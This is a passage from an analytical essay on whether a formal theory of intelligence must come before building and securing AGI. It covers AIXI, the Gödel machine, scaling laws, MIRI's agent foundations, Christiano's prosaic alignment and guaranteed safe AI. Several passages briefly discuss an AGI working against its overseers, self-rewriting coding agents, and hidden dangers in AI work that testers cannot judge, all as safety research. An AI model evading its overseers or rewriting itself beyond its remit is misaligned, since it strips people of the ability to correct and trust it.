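One chapter of Legg's thesis began as another attempt to scale AIXI down and ended with a new formula for *temporal difference learning*, a standard way of improving estimates of future reward. Researchers usually tune the method's learning rate by hand, but the new formula, which Hutter derived, sets it automatically. In Legg's test on a chain of 21 states, the new method learned faster and ended up more accurate than the usual one. However, Legg admitted that the equations no longer looked much like AIXI.

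By the end of 2009, Legg was working among neuroscientists in London. In a blog post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009), he wrote that computing power was unlikely to remain the obstacle to AGI and that the main question was finding the right algorithms. He saw the brain as "a fairly sensible looking AGI design", with reinforcement learning at its base. He considered the cortex the hard part, but guessed that within ten years deep belief networks (an early kind of deep learning) and similar methods would be powerful enough to fill its role in an AGI. He thought roughly human-level AGI was most likely to arrive in 2025, with a 90% range from 2018 to 2036.

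The post does not mention AIXI. In a comment below it, Legg explained that each fact about how the brain learns narrows the range of designs that could work. He still used theory as a guide, but that theory was now a collection of separate findings from neuroscience and machine learning. In 2010 he founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman.

### Schmidhuber's two approaches

Jürgen Schmidhuber, who sat on Legg's thesis committee, has worked on both formal theory and working systems. In 2003 he proposed the *Gödel machine*, a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that decides on rewrites. It starts with axioms describing its hardware, code and goal, along with any known facts about its surroundings. While it works, it searches for a proof that switching to a rewritten version now will bring more expected reward than continuing to search, and it makes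 the change only if it finds one.

A Gödel machine would never knowingly make itself worse, provided its axioms are true. But proofs about the payoff of rewriting its own code are very hard to find in a messy world, and some good changes may have no proof. Legg's thesis lists the Gödel machine among several methods that had not come close to making AIXI's power practical.

Schmidhuber's group became known for its work on neural networks. In 1997 he and Sepp Hochreiter published long short-term memory, or LSTM, a network that Google later used for speech recognition and translation. Hochreiter had worked out that earlier networks failed to retain information because the training signal shrinks as it travels back through time. If each step keeps 90% of the signal, only about 0.003% survives after 100 steps. LSTM's memory cells let the signal pass without shrinking. Mathematics guided this design,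 but the theory covered one fault in one kind of network, and Hochreiter did not need a theory of intelligence to find that fault.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) describes a descendant of the Gödel machine that drops the proofs. Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues let a coding agent rewrite its own code, tested each new version and kept a varied collection of those that worked. The agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%.

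### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, gave the best-known argument for relying on computing power rather than human insight in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued from the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, researchers built in what they knew about the problem, which helped until progress levelled off. The breakthrough then came from general methods, chiefly search and learning, that could use ever more computing power. Sutton expected the pattern to continue because computing keeps getting cheaper. He added that the contents of minds are hopelessly complex, so researchers should build in only the methods for discovering those contents.

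Sutton's essay argues against building human knowledge into AI systems, though people often quote it against theory. Universal AI has hardly any built-in knowledge. AIXI starts with no knowledge of chess, grammar or faces, and it consists of the two things Sutton recommends, learning and search, taken to their limit. Sutton's and Hutter's views are closer than their followers sometimes suppose, and in his reading guide for students, Hutter tells beginners to start with Sutton's textbook.

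Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" counts against waiting for a theory. If more computing power keeps turning crude general methods into good ones, a laboratory that waits for the mathematics to be complete will fall behind one that doesn't. The essay also weakens the case for trying to derive the detailed structure of thought in advance. But the history is more complicated than Sutton suggested. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied that the networks behind the breakthrough in image recognition did rely on human knowledge, because people had designed them to recognise an object wherever it appears in the picture.

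Sutton does not regard large language models as fully supporting his position. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that they imitate people, lack real goals and do not learn from the consequences of their own actions. They use huge amounts of computing, but also huge amounts of human knowledge in the form of text. He expected systems that learn from experience to overtake them, which would be another instance of the bitter lesson. The distinction between imitating people and learning from experience has since become harder to draw, because developers now give language models a second stage of training by reinforcement learning. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that this stage teaches models to solve science problems and write code.

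### Language models as approximate Solomonoff induction

Theorists can reasonably reply that deep learning succeeded by approximating their ideal. The argument rests on the link between prediction and compression. If a model gives the next symbol a probability of 1/2, an encoder can store that symbol in 1 bit, but if the probability is 1/8, it needs 3 bits, so better predictions make smaller files. Hutter has run a prize for compressing Wikipedia since 2006 because he thinks good compression requires something like understanding.

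*Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), by Grégoire Delétang, Anian Ruoss and colleagues, including Hutter and Veness, tested this with Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion adjustable numbers, trained mainly on text. Chinchilla compressed patches of images to 43.4% of their original size and recorded speech to 16.4%. PNG, which engineers designed for images, compressed the patches to 58.5%, and FLAC, designed for sound, compressed the speech to 30.3%, so Chinchilla must have learned more than the habits of written English.

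Delétang and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who wants to unpack the file also needs the model. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, while the Wikipedia extract in the study takes up one. Solomonoff's method would give a program of that length almost no weight. It seems fair to reply that the same model can be used for trillions of words, so its length should be spread over all of them. But this makes the likeness to Solomonoff induction looser than the slogan implies.

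*Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), by Jordi Grau-Moya, Tim Genewein and colleagues, again including Hutter and Veness, made a more direct attempt. They generated random programs, ran them on a universal Turing machine with limits on time and memory, and trained networks to predict the output. Apart from the effect of those limits, choosing programs by coin toss produces data with the weights that Solomonoff specified. The predictor with the lowest average error on such data uses the same weights, so training to reduce error pushes a network towards Solomonoff induction without anyone programming the method into it. Larger networks did better, and some of what they learned carried over to other kinds of sequence.

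Developers now describe their work in similar terms. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) writes that most modern AI methods use the intelligence that comes from training a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, on a very large amount of data.

I find no sign in this history, however, that anyone derived language models from Solomonoff's theory.

The theory is more useful for explaining the success of these models than it was for producing them. The engineers at Google who introduced the transformer, the network design behind these models, in 2017 were trying to improve machine translation. The theory describes what a perfect predictor would do, but not why this design and training method get as close as they do.

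Hutter now writes in his reading guide, *Marcus' AI Recommendation Page*, that neural networks "may really be all we need to get to AGI". He still recommends foundations to students because they outlast trends. That is a good reason to study the theory, but his position gives up the strict claim that AGI must be designed from it.

### Scaling laws in place of a theory

Builders without a theory of intelligence use *scaling laws*, which are curves fitted to experiments, to predict how a larger model will perform before they pay for it. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's loss, its average prediction error, falls as a power of the computing used to train it, with an exponent of about 0.05. Ten times the computing therefore cuts the loss by about 11% (10⁻⁰·⁰⁵ ≈ 0.89). Kaplan, now chief science officer at Anthropic, still calls loss an excellent research tool that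 can forecast a model's strength after the first stage of training.

A fitted curve holds only for the methods that produced it. The 2020 results suggested using most of any extra computing to train bigger models. Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that training data should instead grow as fast as the model. Their model, Chinchilla, beat one four times its size that was trained with the same amount of computing.

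Cotra and Denain (2026), of the AI evaluation organisation METR, described a larger surprise in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They analysed figures that OpenAI had published for 13 of its models. The models' log-perplexity, a form of loss, on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If computing grows by the same factor each year, a fixed power law implies that the yearly fall gets smaller. Steady growth along the old curve therefore cannot explain the acceleration, and the curve alone cannot show what caused it.

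The cause may be ordinary. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. gw offers this as the default explanation, not as an established fact. Outsiders have to guess from the dates of model releases whether they are seeing a delayed catch-up or a real change in the rate of progress. A good theory of learning might have helped them tell the difference.

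Models have kept improving without a formal theory of general intelligence. GPT-6.2 Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 games are one sign of this, but the most striking change is in mathematics. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI puts GPT-4's log-perplexity at about 0.91 and reports that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematical results. That improvement would have taken nearly seven years at the old rate but takes about one at the new rate. Researchers can use a scaling law to forecast when a model will reach 0.76, but OpenAI had to build the model to find out what it could prove.

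## Whether a theory must come before AGI can be made safe

In an award acceptance speech at the NIPS machine learning conference in December 2017, the Google researcher Ali Rahimi said that machine learning had become "alchemy". *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) explains that he meant researchers relied more and more on tricks that worked well but that they understood very poorly.

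Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, found this insulting and, more importantly, wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he agreed that understanding is good but replied that working devices have almost always come before the theory that explains them. The steam engine, for example, came before thermodynamics. He compared researchers who stick to methods they have a theory for to someone who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there.

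Rahimi and Recht wrote in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017) that they had not meant "alchemy" as an insult, since alchemy produces practical results. They also did not want a grand theory. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi asked for simple experiments and simple theorems that researchers could use to explain their methods to one another, and said that "math for math's sake won't help". He and several colleagues later suggested removing the parts of an algorithm one at a time to see which matter.

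Rahimi also worried about trust. Live Science's *Google AI Expert* quotes his view that alchemy is fine for photo-sharing services, but that people were now building systems too important for it. LeCun's history of inventions does not resolve this concern. Steam engines worked before thermodynamics, but their boilers kept exploding while engineers learned to make them safe.

The history of cryptography supports LeCun's view less well. "Looking for car keys under the streetlight", written by a teacher of cryptography, compares the field before modern theory to alchemy. A cipher can pass every test its designer thinks of and still be broken by a cleverer opponent. Modern cryptographers therefore specify what an attacker can do and prove, under stated assumptions, that such an attacker will fail. If an AGI might work against the people overseeing it, making it safe could be more like designing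 a cipher than improving a boiler.

### MIRI's argument about rockets

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, made the best-known attempt to develop the theory before AGI is built. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. MIRI initially assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality, according to its 2024 strategy update. Yudkowsky decided this was a mistake, and by about 2003 the organisation had turned to alignment. From 2013 its main research programme was *agent foundations*, the mathematical study of what it means for a machine to pursue goals, reason about itself and build trustworthy successors.

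Yudkowsky explained the programme in a fictional dialogue about the "rocket alignment problem", set in a world where engineers have good aircraft but no calculus or Newtonian mechanics. The engineers plan to reach the Moon by pointing a rocket at it and letting the pilot correct the course. A group of mathematicians suspects the rocket will miss, and studies how to fire a cannonball so that it circles a perfectly round, airless Earth forever. The engineers object that nobody will fire rockets out of cannons. The mathematicians reply that anyone who knew how to reach the Moon could easily solve the cannonball problem, so it is alarming that nobody can.

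*Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory* gives a comparable test for AI, which is whether researchers know how to program a powerful computer to reliably pursue one simple goal, such as making as much diamond as possible. If they did, a large share of alignment research would be complete. The goal is useless, but it avoids the hard question of what people value, so the test isolates the problem of getting a machine to pursue any chosen goal.

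The rocket analogy explains why someone would study unrealistic problems. It does not show that intelligence has a compact theory like Newton's, and it assumes that rocket builders cannot learn by trial and error, although real ones did. MIRI's case also depends on the premise that the first serious failure of a smarter-than-human machine could be permanent. Someone who rejects that premise can accept everything in the dialogue about rockets and still prefer to experiment.

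### An agent inside its own world

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains what MIRI thought was missing by contrasting two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He sees only the screen and acts only through the controller. He can hold every possible version of the game in his head, and he never has to think about his own brain. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot store a complete model of it. She is also made of the same kind of parts as everything around her, so the world can alter or destroy her.

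AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, is a theory of agents like Alexei, who is separate from his environment. Demski and Garrabrant think it is a good theory, and they wanted an equally clear one for agents like Emmy, who is part of the world she acts in. They divide the problem into four overlapping parts: how an agent should choose when its choice is itself a fact about the world, how it can model a world larger than itself, how it can build a more intelligent successor that still pursues the original agent's goals, and how it can stop its components from pursuing goals that conflict with its own.

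The anvil problem is a well-known example of what can go wrong. Every environment that AIXI considers takes in actions from outside, and none contains the computer that runs AIXI. AIXI therefore cannot represent the fact that a blow to that computer would end its ability to choose. An AIXI-like robot curious about falling objects might drop an anvil on its own head to see what happened. Hutter disputes this conclusion, pointing out that people long believed in souls separate from their bodies and mostly got along fine. Critics reply that people also feel pain, which teaches them to protect their bodies whatever they believe about souls.

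Demski and Garrabrant describe a stranger failure, in which an agent that reasons about its own behaviour chooses $5 over $10. The agent knows its own program and the rules of the situation, and it looks for proofs about what each choice would bring. If it finds a proof that taking the $5 brings more than taking the $10, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. Now consider this statement:

*P*: if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0.

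Suppose that *P* has a proof. Given enough time, the agent finds it and takes the $5. The first half of *P* is then true. The second half is true as well, because in standard logic an "if" statement counts as true whenever its condition is false, and the agent does not take the $10. So if *P* is provable, *P* is true, and the agent's own logic can establish this. A theorem that Martin Löb proved in 1955 completes the trap:

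$$\Box(\Box P\rightarrow P)\rightarrow\Box P$$

The box means "it is provable that". By Löb's theorem, if a system can prove "a proof of *P* would make *P* true", then it can prove *P*. The agent therefore finds the proof and takes the $5. More thinking time doesn't help, because the reasoning contains no error.

No language model chooses its actions by searching for proofs like this, so critics can fairly question the example's relevance to real systems. MIRI's researchers argued that if nobody can write down correct reasoning for such a simple choice, nobody understands goal-directed reasoning well enough to predict what a much more capable machine will do. They did not predict that a future machine would turn down a $10 note. The example shows a gap in the theory, but it leaves open whether engineers must fill that gap to build a safe system, since people choose the $10 without having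 solved the problem.

### What became of agent foundations

MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reports that a mostly secret project begun in 2017 had "largely failed". It sought practical foundations for AI that did not rely on gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, did not know whether to blame the team's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. The verdict of failure is often misquoted. It did not cover MIRI's separate work on agent foundations, which continued alongside the project and produced, among other things, Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's *infra-Bayesianism*, a framework for reasoning when the true world may not be among the possibilities an agent can consider.

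MIRI (2024) announced in its June 2024 newsletter that its agent foundations team was leaving to work independently, because Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic that such research would yield significant results in time. Demski wrote more bluntly in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that MIRI had eliminated the team. A MIRI employee, giving a personal view during a fundraiser, still called the team's work a "slam dunk at the time" because many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency (MIRI, 2025).

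MIRI said in its strategy update that the field, including MIRI itself, had made little progress relative to what was needed. It did not decide that AGI could be safe without a deeper theory, and it now seeks an international agreement to halt work on smarter-than-human AI until human understanding has drastically improved. Soares and Yudkowsky go further and think people should first enhance their own intelligence and leave alignment to the smarter people who result. MIRI's history is therefore good evidence that the theory is hard to produce on a deadline, but much weaker evidence about whether safety requires it.

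*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) continues the mathematical work by studying *joint AIXI*, a version of AIXI that predicts its own actions together with the inputs it receives from the world, as if one set of rules produced both. Researchers had long assumed that this obvious fix would fail, but nobody had proved it.

Wyeth and Hutter found that joint AIXI can fail to learn a very simple world, where the reward copies the action, so the agent gets 1 for doing 1 and 0 for doing 0. For some sequences of actions, its confidence in this rule never settles at 100%. This is partly because some programs stop producing output, so the probabilities of the possible next symbols add up to less than 1. When Wyeth and Hutter rescaled them to add up to 1, the predictor eventually learned any world without randomness, whatever actions the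 agent took. They do not know whether this extends to worlds with randomness, or whether the original version would ever fail in practice, since no computer could generate the action sequences that cause the failure and the agent might never choose them.

Wyeth has also proposed a remedy for the anvil problem. Suppose engineers harmlessly interfere with the agent's computer, so that its arm moves right when it would have moved left. The usual extension of AIXI to such cases would treat the move as an ordinary bad choice. Wyeth's version works out what the agent would have chosen and compares that with what its camera shows. After enough tests, the agent should learn that events inside a particular box stop its choices from taking effect, and so avoid dropping anything heavy on the box. The agent still cannot represent itself as a computer, and Wyeth could not prove that practical approximations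 would behave as well.

Both remedies apply to an agent alone in its world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes what happens when there are two agents. AIXI considers only worlds that are easier to compute than AIXI itself, so it cannot consider a world containing a second AIXI. MIRI researchers found a way around this in 2015 with *reflective oracles*, idealised devices that answer questions about programs that can themselves consult the device. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of the resulting agent, which a computer can approximate ever more closely. But the theory still assumes unlimited computing power, so it is unclear what it implies about a machine that makes itself more intelligent, the case that worried MIRI most.

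### Christiano's alternative

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who later became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, argued in 2016 that "prosaic" AGI should probably be the largest focus of alignment research. By this he meant AGI that developers reach by scaling up known techniques, without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. He put the chance of this at more than 10%. Nobody knew how to align such a system. Reinforcement learning could train a machine to maximise a company's profits, for example, but it offered no ready way to make a machine pursue what people actually want. Building the system would not show researchers how to align it, since by assumption it would involve no deep discoveries. But the relevant methods already existed for researchers to study, and much of what they learned would probably apply to other kinds of AGI.

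Researchers at MIRI objected that aligning a prosaic AGI was probably infeasible, and that people would be in serious trouble if they built AGI before understanding intelligence much more deeply. Yudkowsky also worried that a system trained to do something would mostly do it but have odd quirks, and that these quirks might build up if developers used each AI to help train the next.

Christiano replied that proving a problem cannot be solved is very hard, because the argument has to rule out every possible solution. None of the arguments he knew of came close to doing so. If alignment did turn out to be infeasible, he wanted to find out early, because strong evidence would give governments and companies a reason to coordinate on a different path.

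Christiano's first premise has held up well, since today's most capable systems came from scaling up neural networks. Research on existing methods has also produced results. In 2017 he, Leike, Legg and three others published a way to train a system from human comparisons. People watched pairs of short clips of the system's behavior and picked the better one in each pair. A second network learned to predict their choices and supplied the reward used to train the system. A simulated robot learned from about 900 comparisons to do a backflip, a movement that would be hard to specify in a formula. Developers later used the same approach to make language models follow instructions.

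MIRI can reply that this success covers only behaviour that people can judge. A person can tell a good backflip from a bad one, but may not notice a hidden danger in a thousand-page engineering plan. Experiments on today's systems cannot fully answer that worry, because it concerns machines whose work is beyond their testers' understanding. The worry is a reason for more research on oversight and for caution about what to build, but it does not show that only a formal theory of intelligence could solve the problem.

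Legg had criticised MIRI's plan much earlier, in a blog post he wrote before co-founding DeepMind. It seemed to him that MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, considered AGI so dangerous that only one centrally coordinated effort to build a provably correct system could be safe. He thought relying on a single, highly constrained design meant "almost certain failure". He wanted an organisation that would back several promising teams and drop those that made no progress, as a venture capital firm does.

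This is a strong argument about who is likely to build AGI first. If one team insists on proofs and its competitors do not, the competitors will probably finish first, and the proofs will protect nobody. The argument is weaker as a plan for safety. A venture capitalist can afford nine failures for one success because a failed company loses only the money invested in it, but if one of ten AGI projects failed in the way MIRI feared, the other nine might not make up for it.

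### Proving what a system will do

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed a way to seek proofs of safety without requiring a theory of intelligence. Their approach has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a proof that others can check, showing that the system meets the specification in every situation the world model allows, or that the chance of a violation stays below some limit.

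Take a delivery robot in a hospital corridor. The world model says that the robot detects any person at least 5 metres ahead, takes up to half a second to react and then slows by at least 2 metres per second every second. To keep the example short, suppose that people stand still. The specification says that the robot must never hit anyone. At a speed of *v*, the longest distance it needs to stop is

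$$d = 0.5v+\frac{v^2}{2\times 2}$$

At 3 metres per second, the stopping distance is 1.5 + 2.25 = 3.75 metres. It is shorter at lower speeds, so the verifier can prove that a robot limited to 3 metres per second always stops in time. A large neural network that nobody understands can plan the route, as long as a simple controller enforces the speed limit and brakes when the sensor detects someone. The proof covers what the robot does to people, and it doesn't require a definition of intelligence.

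But suppose the floor is wet, and the robot now slows by only 1 metre per second every second. It needs 1.5 + 4.5 = 6 metres to stop, so it hits the person it detected 5 metres away. The proof contains no mistake, but it assumed a dry floor.

Critics of guaranteed safe AI make this point about larger systems. Nobody has an adequate mathematical model of a hospital, let alone an economy or how millions of people will respond to a machine's advice.

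Dalrymple and colleagues think a model can be useful without describing everything. It can make pessimistic assumptions. For example, if engineers assume that every floor is wet, a speed limit of 2.7 metres per second keeps the stopping distance just under 5 metres. The model can also include uncertainty, so that the proof gives an upper limit on the probability of harm rather than a guarantee that harm will never happen. As the system runs, it can compare the model's predictions with events and switch to a safe fallback when they disagree. AI could help write more detailed models for people to inspect.

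These replies work well for the robot, because it can hurt people in only a few ways and stopping is nearly always safe. They are less convincing for an AGI that gives medical advice or negotiates contracts. A pessimistic enough model would rule out almost everything useful, and there may be no safe fallback like the robot's brake. If an AI writes the model, people also have to find whatever it left out, which is hard for the same reason that judging the AI's other work is hard. The approach is therefore most promising for well-defined jobs, such as controlling a machine or part of a power grid. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set up a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, to develop the approach, with Dalrymple as its first director.

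An AI that writes proofs about software could greatly reduce the work they require. Experts needed about 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of an operating system. Users would not have to trust the AI, because a simple program can check every step of its proofs. Developers could let it make many attempts and keep only a proof that passes.

Software suits this kind of proof because much of the required world model already exists. People can write down in full the rules that determine what each instruction in a programming language does. But the proofs hold only if the hardware follows those rules. In 2014 researchers showed that a program could flip bits in some memory chips by repeatedly reading neighbouring rows, which ordinary models of software don't account for.

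Outside the computer, someone has to discover the rules by measurement and decide what counts as harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists defining a system's purpose and checking that the system works as specified as separate research areas. AI-written proofs would make only the checking easier. A computer could take a fraction of a second to verify the hospital robot's stopping distance, but someone would still have to measure how slippery the floor gets.
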